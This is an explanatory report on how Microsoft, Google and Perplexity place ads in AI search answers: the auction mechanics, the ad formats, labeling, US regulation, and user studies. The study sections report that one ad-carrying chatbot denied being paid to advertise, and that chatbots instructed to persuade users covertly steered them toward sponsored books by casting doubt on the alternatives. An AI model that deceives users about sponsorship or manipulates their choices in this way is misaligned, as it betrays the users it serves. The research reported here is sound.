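# Ads in AI search answers at Microsoft, Google and Perplexity

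## How advertising came to AI search answers

An AI search answer is text that a search engine's language model writes in reply to a query, usually with links to sources. Since 2023, three companies have shown paid content in or beside such answers: Microsoft (which owns Bing), Google, and Perplexity, a start-up built entirely around AI answers. Microsoft's chat assistant had ads from the day it launched in February 2023. Google and Perplexity began showing ads in the autumn of 2024. Two years later, Microsoft and Google are still adding ads, while Perplexity has stopped showing them.

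The two larger companies built these ads on ordinary search advertising, the business that already paid for their search engines.

### The search ad auction

An ordinary search engine uses two separate systems to fill its results page. One ranks web pages by how well they seem to match the query. Its results are called organic, meaning that nobody paid for them to appear. The other system picks ads. Advertisers state in advance which searches interest them and how much they would pay, usually per click. Each query then triggers an automatic ad auction, which decides which ads appear and what each advertiser pays. The winning ads go in set positions, typically above or below the organic results, under a label such as "Sponsored". Under the search companies' own rules, paying for ads does not affect the organic results.

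Because the advertiser pays only when someone clicks, a high bid on an ad that nobody clicks earns the search company nothing. The auction therefore multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of a click. For example, if advertiser A bids $2 a click with an estimated 5% chance of a click, and advertiser B bids $3 with an estimated 2% chance, A ranks higher because its ad is expected to earn 10 cents each time it is shown, compared with 6 cents for B's.

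- A's score: $2 × 0.05 = 0.10
- B's score: $3 × 0.02 = 0.06

A wins despite bidding less than B, and pays about $1.20 a click instead of its full $2 bid. That price is the lowest bid that would still have matched B's score, 0.06 divided by 0.05. The search company then earns an average of six cents each time it shows A's ad. If it had ranked by bid alone and charged the winner the runner-up's bid, B would have won at $2 a click and brought in an average of four cents per showing. B can still overtake A by bidding more than $5 or by writing an ad that more than one user in thirty clicks.

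Real auctions also depend on the quality of the ad and the page it links to, and on the user's location and device. Ads that score below a minimum don't run, so many searches show no ads, whatever the bids.

### From a page of links to one answer

Google's AI search answers come in two forms. AI Overviews are summaries that Google shows at the top of the ordinary results page for some queries. AI Mode is a separate conversational interface where users can ask follow-up questions. Microsoft's main AI search product is a chat-style assistant, which it launched as Bing Chat and later renamed Copilot. Perplexity replies to each query with a written answer and suggests further questions.

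In all of these, the answer takes up space that links and ads used to share. Schwartz's *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (2026) notes that Google has officially shown up to four ads with its search results since 2016. In the example above, B comes second, so it gets one of the four places and pays for its clicks. If there were room for only one ad, B would not appear and the search company would lose that income.

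An AI answer also reads as if one author wrote it, whereas a page of links visibly comes from many authors and shows ads where regular users expect them. In AI Mode, a paid entry can appear inside a list of recommendations. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes such an ad as indistinguishable in position from the organic recommendations, which leaves the "Sponsored" label as the main thing that sets it apart.

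AI search gives the search company more information about what a user wants. In its advice to marketers, Google gives the example of a user who asks for a table comparing coffee-brewing methods by taste, ease of use and equipment, and then for the best grind size for each. Someone who typed "coffee maker" into a search box would have revealed far less. AI Mode searches are on average three times as long as traditional ones, according to Google figures reported in Sood's *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (2026). In The Keyword's summary, Google tells advertisers that its system will use the whole conversation, including its own answers, to match an ad. If that context lets Google find a user who is twice as likely to click, the ad's auction score doubles at the same bid.

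Google's results suggest that by the autumn of 2026 better matching had not made up for the lost ad places. Google's search revenue growth slowed for a second straight quarter, and the company named lower earnings from AI Mode as one reason, as Southern reported in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026). Rijo writes in *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (2026) that AI Mode had reduced the number of search ad slots, but that total advertising revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, still rose 10.5% to about $82 billion.

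### Microsoft

Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat on February 7, 2023, with ads already in it. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft explores sharing Bing Chat ad revenue with publishers* later corrected outlets that had reported the ads as new. The company had carried over its existing search ads. Yusuf Mehdi, the executive in charge of consumer marketing, acknowledged this the next day in an interview with Mathews (2023), *The new Bing is out*. Mehdi said Microsoft did not yet know what the ideal ad would look like and had only begun to ask advertisers, because the project had been secret until the launch. It had not decided whether to embed labeled ads in the chat or make them smaller or rarer. Mehdi expected "fewer ads in that chat experience" but better ones, with a higher return for the advertiser.

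Winning users from Google mattered more to Microsoft than the number of ads each user saw. Bing had less than 10% of desktop search in the United States, against Google's 84%, and Microsoft's finance chief had told investors that each additional percentage point of the market was worth $2 billion in revenue. But the language model was expensive to run, and Mehdi expected advertising to remain Bing's main source of income.

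The later steps were these:

- May and September 2023: Microsoft offered its chat ads to other companies' apps and online services, then announced a format called Compare & Decide Ads, as the post archive of Microsoft Advertising, its ad business, records.
- October 2024: Microsoft redesigned Copilot. Changes to the assistant were the top story in Microsoft Advertising's *Copilot enhancements and other updates for November* (2024).
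- 2026: Microsoft introduced AI Max, which uses AI to match ads to a wider range of queries and to adapt the ads to them. It began as a pilot that, The Keyword noted, mirrored a Google product of the same name, and Microsoft Advertising (2026) put it at the head of its August product news.
- Late October 2026: Ads started to appear beside the answer box on Bing's results page, and Microsoft confirmed them on November 19, as Schwartz reported in *Microsoft Ads In AI Overviews on Bing* (2026). In Microsoft's example, a user who asks about a trip to Snowdonia gets an itinerary with a hotel's ad next to it.
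- November 9, 2026: Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Showing Ads At Top Of AI Mode Results*, found both text ads and shopping ads above the answers in Bing's conversational search, and more ads on follow-up questions.
- November 27, 2026: Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot*, published a user's screenshot of ads in a Copilot reply. Schwartz could not reproduce it in a dozen or so attempts, and thought such ads had been around since earlier in the year.

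In 2026 Microsoft adopted Google's names for its own AI search features, which makes the two companies' products easy to confuse. Bing now has an "AI Mode" and, on its results page, "AI Overviews". By late November Microsoft was testing a return to the older Copilot name for the answer box, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Bing Testing Renaming AI Overviews To Copilot Search Again*. Bing's ads in that box run through AI Max and Performance Max, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Microsoft Advertising zeigt Anzeigen in den AI Overviews von Bing*. In a Performance Max campaign, software rather than the advertiser decides where the ads go.

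These examples don't look much like Mehdi's "fewer ads", although they don't show how many ads appear overall. The ads also fell short of the promise of better ads in one test. In *Microsoft To Fix Bing AI Mode Ad Targeting* (2026), Schwartz describes asking Bing's AI Mode for tips on SEO (search engine optimization, or getting a website to rank well) and then for tools that could help, and seeing ads for construction tools. A Microsoft manager replied on December 3 that the company was "hard at work fixing this", but a second try immediately afterwards brought up construction tools again.

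### Google

Google introduced ads in AI answers later and had far more search revenue at risk. Investors worried that AI summaries would reduce income from search, by far its most lucrative business. In *Google begins wide rollout of ads in AI overview search results*, Heinzl (2024) interpreted the first ads as an attempt to show investors that costly AI projects could earn money.

- May 2024: Google introduced AI Overviews and said it would start testing ads in them.
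- October 3, 2024: Google began showing the ads to everyone in the United States who used its mobile app. In a demonstration for reporters, a question about grass stains on jeans produced cleaning instructions followed by ads for two laundry products.
- May 21, 2025: Google (2025) extended the ads in AI Overviews to desktop computers in the United States and started to test ads in AI Mode, both below the answers and within them.
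- Late 2025: In October Google confirmed that ads in AI Overviews would reach other English-speaking markets by the end of the year, according to Shah (2025), in *Google to expand Ads in AI Overviews beyond US*. Its documentation came to list twelve countries, which Omnius' *Google Expands Ads in AI Overviews Across 12 Countries* sets out, from Canada and India to Kenya and Singapore. Users also began to post screenshots of ads in AI Mode; Search Engine Land collected early ones, including an ad on a query about heating and air-conditioning repair.
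- January 2026: Google launched a pilot of Direct Offers, which lets brands put deals in front of people who are shopping with AI Mode.
- May 20, 2026: Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced two AI Mode formats, both with text by its Gemini model. Conversational Discovery ads fit their wording to the user's question, and Highlighted Answers place a labeled ad in a list of recommendations. Search Engine Land gives their status at the time as tests in the United States, on mobile and desktop.
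- October 28, 2026: Google took ads in AI Mode to ten more countries, including Australia, Canada and India, and said that Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom would follow before the end of the year. In the United States it launched what it calls multiturn ads, which appear on follow-up questions, as Schwartz reported in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (2026).

The ads on follow-up questions were live within days. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) reconstructs a session that Schwartz recorded on November 6. Schwartz asked which foldable phone to buy. AI Mode named five and compared them, and four ads for phones appeared underneath. Schwartz then asked whether one of them, the iPhone Duo, needed a case. AI Mode recommended getting one, and four ads for cases followed. Ads also appeared on the third and fourth questions.

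Those two turns contained eight paid products. In the same weeks, Schwartz saw AI Mode answer a single query with four ads, the old maximum for ordinary search. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) also reported four sponsored placements in one answer to a shopping query. Over a whole conversation, ad slots are less scarce than they look on a single screen, and Google can ease the shortage further by letting ads follow the user from question to question. Google has published nothing on how often these ads run, so how far it has done this is unknown. It has so far kept ads out of Gemini, its separate chatbot, and has twice said it has no plans to introduce them there.

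### Perplexity

When Perplexity launched its ads in November 2024, it handled about 100 million queries a week. Google soon reported more than five trillion searches a year, nearly a thousand times as many. Perplexity pitched advertisers on its audience, claiming that 80% of its users had an undergraduate degree and 30% held a senior leadership position, according to Goodwin in *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*.

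The format was also new. A brand paid for one of the follow-up questions that Perplexity suggests beside an answer. The question was labeled "sponsored", and if a user chose it, Perplexity's own system wrote the reply. The job site Indeed, the grocer Whole Foods Market and two advertising agencies were among the first to try it, and at first only users in the United States saw the ads. Goodwin wondered at the time how users would react, since many had left Google for Perplexity at least partly to avoid ads. Perplexity began to withdraw the ads in late 2025, about a year after the launch.

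## How an ad is chosen, written and placed

Most ads in AI search answers begin as ordinary search ads. The advertiser sets up a campaign much as before, and the search company uses software to decide whether an ad fits the conversation, where to put it and, increasingly, how to word it. Perplexity instead sold advertisers sponsored questions.

### Copilot and its ad voice

When Microsoft redesigned Copilot in October 2024, it put ads in a block below the organic answer. It also began using the whole conversation in a session to trigger ads, not only the last prompt, as it explained in *Transforming audience engagement with generative AI* (2024). Microsoft's example was a list of five scuba diving experiences in Alexandria, Egypt. A user who has asked about Alexandria and then about diving might finish with "Which is best for a beginner?" Advertisers would have nothing to bid on in that prompt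 alone, but the earlier prompts make diving schools a clear match.

Copilot introduces the ad block in its own words. Microsoft calls this feature ad voice and defines it as "a summary that acknowledges the organic response and introduces the message from advertisers". Microsoft's AI can also help write the ad itself. In *An ads ecosystem built for the AI era* (April 2026), the company announced a way for advertisers to rule out particular terms.

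Microsoft said it chose the design to separate organic from sponsored content more clearly and to make ads feel "more inviting and natural to the conversation". These aims conflict, because a clear separation makes an ad easy to skip, while a smooth introduction from the assistant that has just answered the question encourages the user to read on.

In *Transforming the future of audience engagement* (March 2025), a post for advertisers, Microsoft added the principle that organic responses are "never influenced by sponsored content". The rule still allows the answer to affect which ad is chosen. It doesn't cover ad voice, the text Copilot writes to introduce an ad. Microsoft offered outsiders no way to check whether it follows the rule.

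The same post announced Showroom ads, which Microsoft planned to pilot with selected clients that April. A user who asks about a product and seems ready to buy may be invited to a sponsored space, where the brand's material appears alongside Copilot's replies to further questions. Microsoft planned to add "brand agents", chatbots that represent the advertiser, later. The brand's material can affect what the user asks next, even if advertising doesn't influence any of the replies.

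Microsoft chose to place ads below the answer in Copilot, but it has not done so in all its products. By November 2026, Bing's AI Mode was showing ads above its answers.

### How Google matches an ad to an AI Overview

Google can put an ad above, below or within an AI Overview. Ads above and below go through the existing auction, and Google allows them in every market that has AI Overviews, more than 200 in all. An ad within the overview must also win the auction, but Google sets further conditions for it in *About ads and AI Overviews*. Google's system must detect that the user may want to buy something, and the ad must be relevant to both the query and the text of the overview.

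Google's example is the query "why is my pool green and how do I clean it". The overview might suggest testing the water, removing debris or vacuuming, and Google can then show ads for pool vacuum cleaners, even though the user never mentioned them. Because a suggestion in the overview can lead to an ad, Google has a financial reason to prefer answers that mention things to buy, but nothing in its documentation suggests that it writes overviews with ads in mind.

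An ad's eligibility depends on how the advertiser has chosen its searches. With exact match, an ad can run only on searches that mean the same as the advertiser's keyword. Phrase match also allows searches that include that meaning, and broad match allows related ones. For ads within overviews, Google at first required broad match or a more automated method, such as AI Max, Performance Max or a Shopping campaign. Its reason was that few advertisers bid on long questions like the one about the green pool.

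Google began relaxing this rule in September 2026 with what it called a small experiment, and updated its documentation on October 28. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode*, confirmed in December that the change was live. Exact and phrase match keywords are now eligible when a query expresses "direct commercial intent", but not when it is a broader, exploratory question. If a shop bids on "pool vacuum cleaners" with exact match, its ad can now appear when someone types those words, but not when someone asks why the pool is green. Google has not publicly defined where direct intent begins, as PPC Land's *Exact and phrase match keywords gain AI Mode ads in Google test* points out.

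Google does not show ads within AI Overviews on some subjects. Its list includes adult content, alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare, politics "and more", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries* (December 2025). Google's rules for ads above and below the overview contain no equivalent list. The list also does not determine which ads can appear in AI Mode, where Google has confirmed a test of healthcare ads for English-language queries in the United States, according to the marketing agency Browser Media in *Ads in AI Mode and GML 2026 highlights*.

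Google justifies putting ads inside answers by arguing that they save the user a search. *New ways for marketers to reach customers with AI Overviews and Lens* gives the example of someone with grass-stained jeans, who would otherwise have to search again to find a stain remover. Google used similar reasoning for AI Mode in May 2025, when it said it might show an ad for a website builder to someone who asks how to build a website for a small business, because they may need a builder next. Google also said that people found the ads in overviews helpful, citing internal data without giving figures. An unpaid link to a stain remover would save the same search, though, so the argument supports showing products but has little bearing on whether payment should help decide which ones.

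### Ads with text by Gemini

Google assembles an ordinary product ad in AI Mode from the retailer's product feed, an uploaded file of names, prices and descriptions, according to *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce* (Adam, 2026). The ad therefore contains little that the retailer wrote as advertising. For the two formats that Google announced on May 20, 2026, its Gemini model also writes new text.

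- **Conversational Discovery ads:** In Google's example, someone wants low-maintenance ways to make a home smell like a spa or a rainy forest, and Gemini writes an ad that picks out the product features that fit. Google's sample ad was for a Pura fragrance diffuser, as Practical Ecommerce's *Takeaways on Google's New AI Ad Features* notes.
- **Highlighted Answers:** When someone asks for the best language apps for a trip, a paid entry, Duolingo in the sample, can take a place among the recommendations.

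Both contain what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", in which Gemini "evaluates and synthesizes information about a product or service". The explainer appears next to the advertiser's own material, and both are labeled "Sponsored". Google argued that the explainer "ensures transparency and builds trust".

The explainer may be independent in that the advertiser doesn't write it, but Google's pitch to advertisers suggests that Gemini isn't free to conclude that the product is a poor choice. In *Ads in AI Mode*, Google promises formats that "explain exactly why your product is the best answer to a question". The May announcement says that in a related format, AI-powered Shopping ads, Gemini writes an explainer on why the product "may be the right choice" for the shopper. An independent reviewer might recommend a cheaper diffuser or no diffuser at all, but Google gave no example of an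 explainer that does either. Google also has a financial interest in the text, since it usually earns money when someone clicks.

To support the formats, Google reported that 75% of people make faster, more confident decisions using AI Mode. The figure comes from an Ipsos survey that Google commissioned in December 2025, five months before it announced the formats. Ipsos asked 13,189 online shoppers in 25 countries who already used AI Overviews or AI Mode for shopping, so the sample left out people who had given up on both features. Their answers are about AI Mode as a whole, so they can't show that ads in it help anyone decide.

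### A search for golf shoes

On November 12, 2026, search consultant Glenn Gabe posted two screenshots of an AI Mode conversation about FootJoy golf shoes. Rijo went through the screenshots in detail. AI Mode described a waterproof leather upper and replaceable spikes, then asked several questions, including whether the user wanted men's or women's sizes and whether they preferred shoes without spikes.

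A block labeled "Sponsored" appeared directly below. Its heading began "If you're exploring these walking models" and then introduced some options from local retailers. Below the heading were cards for four pairs of shoes, each from a different shop. The answer's sources appeared under the ads. Each carried Google's name and logo and linked to an entry in Google's own product database. Clicking one opened a panel with more paid listings, under the title "Sponsored Stores".

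| Part of the screen | Paid? | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the shoes and closing questions | No | AI Mode's |
| Heading of the ad block | Part of the paid block | In AI Mode's voice |
| Four product cards | Yes | Product details from the shops |
| Source cards | Not marked as paid | Product descriptions, under Google's name |
| "Sponsored Stores" in the product panel | Yes | Store listings |

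The heading serves the same purpose as Microsoft's ad voice. It introduces products from four shops, so no single shop is likely to have written it. It described all four shops as local, but only two of the cards gave a location, both in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. AI Mode had just asked about men's or women's sizes, and all four cards advertised men's shoes.

The unpaid part of the screen also contained sales language. One source card, part of the evidence for the answer, began "Our softest foam combined with premium leather", which reads like the manufacturer's own copy.

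### Is there still a boundary between ad and answer?

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed what the main AI companies had published about their ads as of early May 2026. They found that the companies were generally cautious, labeling ads clearly and keeping them visually separate from the answer. Researchers had proposed much bolder schemes, including auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the model's choice of words. Qiu and Mei found no company that had publicly described an auction for placing paid content in the generated text.

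The review covers the companies' own descriptions, not what users saw on screen. It includes Copilot and AI Overviews but has no separate entry for ads in AI Mode. Google announced its new ad formats for AI Mode about two weeks after the date of the documents reviewed.

Copilot's ad block fits the pattern they describe, while Google's new formats fit only half of it. Google's ads are still labeled, but a Highlighted Answer appears inside the list of recommendations with little visual separation. In a Conversational Discovery ad, the ad text and the text around it come from the same family of models and respond to the same question. Users can no longer tell the two apart by style, as they could when an ad was a slogan next to a paragraph of explanation.

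In August, Google began placing rows of shopping ads in the middle of AI Mode answers, according to *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit* (Schwartz, 2026). In October, it tested rows that mixed paid and organic products under headings such as "Sponsored" and "All products". In *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, Schwartz (2026) could not tell from the screenshots whether the items under "All products" were ads. Google replied that it labels every sponsored listing.

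Google's Dan Taylor had earlier told Digiday that the core principle was to keep ads "clearly identified and separate from what we call organic content", though Taylor did not know what the ads would look like. Google has since kept to the labeling more firmly than to the separation. Its documentation, as quoted by Schwartz, now allows ads "directly within or alongside" AI responses, in labeled sections.

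A label also doesn't show what the user would have seen without the ad, which Qiu and Mei consider important. Someone who notices that Duolingo paid for its place can discount that entry, but they still don't know whether another app would have appeared instead or the list would have been shorter.

### Perplexity's paid questions

Qiu and Mei distinguish naming a product from steering what a user does next, and they count Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions as one of the few real examples of steering. The brand paid for the question but could not edit the reply, which Perplexity's system wrote. McKay reported in *Perplexity Begins Experimenting With Ads* that Perplexity promised the ads would not affect the accuracy or objectivity of its answers and that it would not share users' personal information with advertisers. The company said it needed income beyond its $20-a-month subscriptions,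 partly to support its partnerships with publishers.

This arrangement protected the answer better than Google's explainer does, because the reply didn't have to make a case for the product. But the choice of question still helped promote it. One of Perplexity's examples was "How can I use LinkedIn to enhance my job search?" Even an accurate and balanced reply to that will be about LinkedIn, while a reply about which job sites are worth using would also have covered its competitors.

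Most popular search engines have policies against considering ad revenue when they choose which further searches to suggest, according to *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025). The three researchers work at Google Research, one of them also at Purdue University, and they propose a theoretical auction that a company could use to sell such suggestions. Perplexity did not use this auction, and the researchers make no claims about what their employers plan to do.

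In the main example, a user asks about running shoes. The user may run on trails or roads and may be a beginner or experienced, and all four combinations are equally likely. Advertiser 1 sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. Its chance of a sale is 90% with an experienced trail runner, 30% with a beginner trail runner and zero with road runners. Advertiser 2 sells road shoes for beginners and values a sale at $30. Its chance of a sale is 80% with a beginner road runner, 40% with an experienced road runner and zero with trail runners.

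The search company can suggest one question before it shows one ad. Suppose it suggests "I am looking for trail running shoes", and a click or the lack of one reveals which kind of runner the user is. Half the time the user runs on trails. Advertiser 1 then has an average chance of 60%, worth $30. The other half of the time, advertiser 2 has a 60% chance, worth $18. The question is therefore worth:

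½ × $30 + ½ × $18 = $24

The narrower suggestion "I am an experienced trail runner" is worth $20.25 by the same method, so the auction picks the first one. Each advertiser then pays the amount its presence costs the other. The payment covers both changing which question the user sees and taking the ad slot. In this example neither advertiser pays anything, because each wins only when the other has no chance of a sale.

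That result hints at a conflict of interest. The same numbers also give the company's income if it simply ran an ordinary auction after the question, in which the winner pays the value of the second-best ad:

| What the user sees first | Expected value to advertisers | Company's expected income |
|---|---|---|
| No question | $15.00 | $9.00 |
| "I am an experienced trail runner" | $20.25 | $3.75 |
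| "I am looking for trail running shoes" | $24.00 | $0 |

The better the question sorts users, the less the two advertisers compete for the same person, and the less the company earns. The effect would be weaker with many sellers of trail shoes, since they would still bid against each other. Bhawalkar and colleagues design their auction to create the most value for advertisers and leave maximizing the company's income for later work.

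They also examine a simpler system that auctions the question and the ad separately. It can produce very poor results because advertisers bid for a question according to the profit they expect from it, which may be far smaller than the value the question creates. Their proof works for any large enough number of user types. In an example with ten types, each type has one advertiser that is certain to make a sale, worth $1, and a rival with a 99% chance of making one.

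- A question that reveals the user's type lets the right advertiser win every time and creates $1 of value. But the winner must pay 99 cents to beat its rival, so all ten advertisers together would bid only one cent for the question.
- A question that reveals nothing leaves everyone guessing. One advertiser suits three of the ten types, so it has the best odds and wins every time. Its ad is worth about 30 cents on average and costs it about 20, so it would bid about 10 cents for the useless question.

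The useless question wins, and the value created falls from $1 to about 30 cents. The loss grows with more types of user and, as a ratio, has no upper limit. Bhawalkar and colleagues therefore recommend a single auction that chooses the question and the ad together.

Even in that auction, a question adds value only if it helps advertisers make sales. A new runner might benefit most from "How do I avoid knee pain?" But if the response revealed nothing about terrain or experience, that question would be worth $15 in the running-shoe example, the same as no question at all, and either of the two sponsored suggestions would displace it.

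## Labels, and whether people notice them

Microsoft, Google and Perplexity have all labeled the ads in their AI search answers, though not in the same way.

### The labels themselves

Perplexity labeled the suggested question "sponsored", so users could see the label before they chose to ask it. Google also uses "Sponsored", but keeps changing where the label goes. In September 2025 it replaced the labels on individual search ads with one heading for a whole group. A month later it added a "Sponsored results" heading that stays in view as the user scrolls, and a control for hiding the ads, according to PPC Land. In AI Mode, a product listing in the middle of an answer has its own small "Sponsored" tag, above or beside it. The block of four golf shoe listings that Gabe found in November had a single label.

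In September 2026 Google tested AI Mode ads made up of text and links. They had the word "Sponsored" above them but otherwise looked like part of a normal answer (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*). Schwartz thought they looked too organic, but doubted they would get as many clicks as the usual format, because people tend not to click on links in AI answers. If that is right, Google has a commercial reason to make its ads stand out.

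The headings in Google's October test of mixed product rows were less clear. One of the screenshots that Schwartz could not interpret had only the heading "All products". Google says it labels every sponsored listing, which may well be true, since a tag on a single product is easy to miss in a screenshot. But "All products" literally includes the paid ones, so the heading doesn't help people avoid them.

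In Microsoft's earlier Bing Chat, pointing at a sentence could open a small box with an ad at the top, marked "Ad", and the organic link underneath. In Copilot, Microsoft relies on a separate block below the answer to set ads apart.

*Malicious ad served inside Bing's AI chatbot* (2023), a report by the security company Malwarebytes, mentions the Bing Chat label. Malwarebytes had asked Bing Chat where to download Advanced IP Scanner, a tool for network administrators, and got a box that listed an ad first and the program's official website second. The ad led to a site that filtered out security researchers and sent everyone else to a copy of the official page, where the download contained a malicious script. The attacker had broken into the advertising account of a real Australian business and used it to create this ad and another aimed at lawyers.

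Malwarebytes thought the label would be easy to miss. A user who noticed it would have learned only that someone had paid for the ad, and the ad account belonged to a legitimate company. Search advertising already had this problem, and Bing Chat had it too because it served some of the same ads as ordinary Bing search. Malwarebytes reported the ad to Microsoft but did not say how many people had clicked on it.

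### What the US regulator expects

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, issued guidance on paid search results in 2002. It updated the guidance in June 2013, after it had "observed a decline in compliance" (quoted in Weiss, 2013). The agency sent letters to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and to 17 specialized ones. In the letter, Engle (2013), an official in the FTC's advertising division, asked companies to "clearly and prominently distinguish any form of advertising from natural search results". Failing to do so could count as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

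The FTC said in its announcement that the principle holds "regardless of the precise form that search takes now or in the future", which would include AI answers. The guidance also says a text label should go immediately in front of the ad or in the upper left corner of an ad block, according to *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Google's labels in AI Mode come fairly close to this. It is harder to judge whether a small tag is also prominent, particularly when the listing under it looks like the listings around it.

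In May 2023, three months after Bing Chat launched, FTC staff wrote in a post that generative AI output should clearly distinguish organic from paid content, and that people should know if a commercial relationship is steering them toward a product. The agency later removed the post. Gizmodo reported that the agency deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025, most of them written under its previous leadership. The post was only staff commentary on Section 5, so removing it did not change the law, but it had been the clearest statement of how the agency would apply that law to ads in AI answers.

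In a policy statement proposed in 2026, the FTC argued that AI companies may deceive consumers if they distort a system's output for ideological reasons without saying so. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, disclosure would have to be clear and prominent, and a single notice in fine print would not be enough. The same reasoning could apply to undisclosed commercial steering, though the proposal is aimed at ideology.

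A bill in the House of Representatives would go much further. Magaziner (2026), in *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, proposes rules for chatbots and AI search answers with more than 50,000 monthly users:

- The label would have to be visible without scrolling, appear with or before the paid content, and remain there if the user saves or shares the conversation.
- Companies would have to disclose when a commercial arrangement affects how an answer ranks products, or which ones it leaves out.
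- Users could ask whether payment had influenced any reply, and the system could not deny it.
- Companies could not present sponsored content as the result of "organic AI reasoning" when it is not.

The rule on omissions would cover Qiu and Mei's question about what the user would have seen without the ad. Google's "independent AI explainer" might violate the last rule, although Google could reply that it labels the explainer as sponsored. The bill dates from August 2026 and is not law.

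### Do people see the label?

Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked ads into its replies (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024; final version published in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*). Each reply that contained an ad had a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right, modeled on the labels on Google's search ads and Bing Chat's early ads. Clicking the link opened a window that listed the advertised products and explained why the user had seen them.

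The researchers recruited 179 people, told them the study was about the chatbot's personality, and had them spend about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabeled ads and some saw labeled ads. In the labeled groups, about half said afterwards that they had not noticed the label, and only a handful clicked on it. Across the ad groups, the chatbot promoted products an average of almost eight times per conversation, so people in the labeled groups had several chances to see the label.

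Most people in the ad groups noticed products or brands, but many didn't think of them as ads. One assumed that the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others thought the advertisers' links were references. With the better of the two models, people rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful when it carried unlabeled ads than when it carried none. Adding the label lowered those ratings. A company that labels its ads more clearly may therefore lose some of its users' goodwill, at least in the short run.

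About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads instead of clicking on the label, and several told it to stop. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

The study used two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (released in May 2024), and newer ones can probably weave in an ad more smoothly. The position of the label matters more for a comparison with today's products. Tang and colleagues put it after the reply, at the bottom right, whereas FTC staff recommend placing it in front of the ad or at the upper left. Google's "Sponsored" tag is next to the listing or above it, and people probably miss it less often than they missed the study's label. The study tested only one design, so the size of the difference is unknown.

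### Does the label change what people choose?

Someone may see a label and still follow the recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose one book from a catalog of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

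Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favored. The detection score is the average share of guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

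| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

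Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, and the results were similar for all five models.

That share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Labels could still have an effect, because the published standard errors imply a 95% range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, and the researchers chose their sample size to detect differences of around 10. The two groups also came from separate experiments a few weeks apart, in January and February 2026. Even a 12-point fall would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

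One possible reason, based on the conversations, is that the label marked only the sponsored book. The chatbot praised that book, but it also raised doubts about the others or described them flatly, and nothing marked those comments. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Doubts about the alternatives had the strongest statistical link with choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions and then by personal appeals to the reader. The researchers did not vary these tactics, so the links may not be causal. Some chatbots in the labeled group presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

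Participants had little at stake in their choice of book. When the researchers offered them a dollar in place of the book they had just chosen, between 61% and 70% of each group took it. People may be easier to steer when they care so little about the result, and someone buying a washing machine might pay more attention to the label. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, while a real ad system picks products that suit the user, which could make persuasion easier.

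No company has described a product that works like the persuading chatbot. Microsoft says that Copilot's ad block is separate from the answer and that ads don't influence the answer, and it doesn't describe Copilot criticizing the organic suggestions. The neutral chatbot is a closer match, though it put unlabeled sponsored books first in the same row as the others.

Google's new formats fall between the two. Gemini writes in favor of the paid product and fits the text to the user's question, much as the persuading chatbot did. But Google doesn't say that the rest of the answer plays down the alternatives, the tactic Salvi and colleagues found most closely linked to people's choices. The 61.2% figure is therefore a warning about what current models can do if a company asks them to sell, rather than an estimate of what AI Mode does now.

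### Where people want a labeled ad

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked where in an answer an ad should go. They took 258 real chatbot conversations, matched each with an ad, and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Twelve students and researchers compared these versions two at a time, once with the ad marked "Sponsored" and once without the mark. Each time, they answered six questions, including which version they preferred overall and which ad they would be more likely to click. This produced 18,576 judgments (258 conversations × 6 pairs of positions × 2 labeling conditions × 6 questions).

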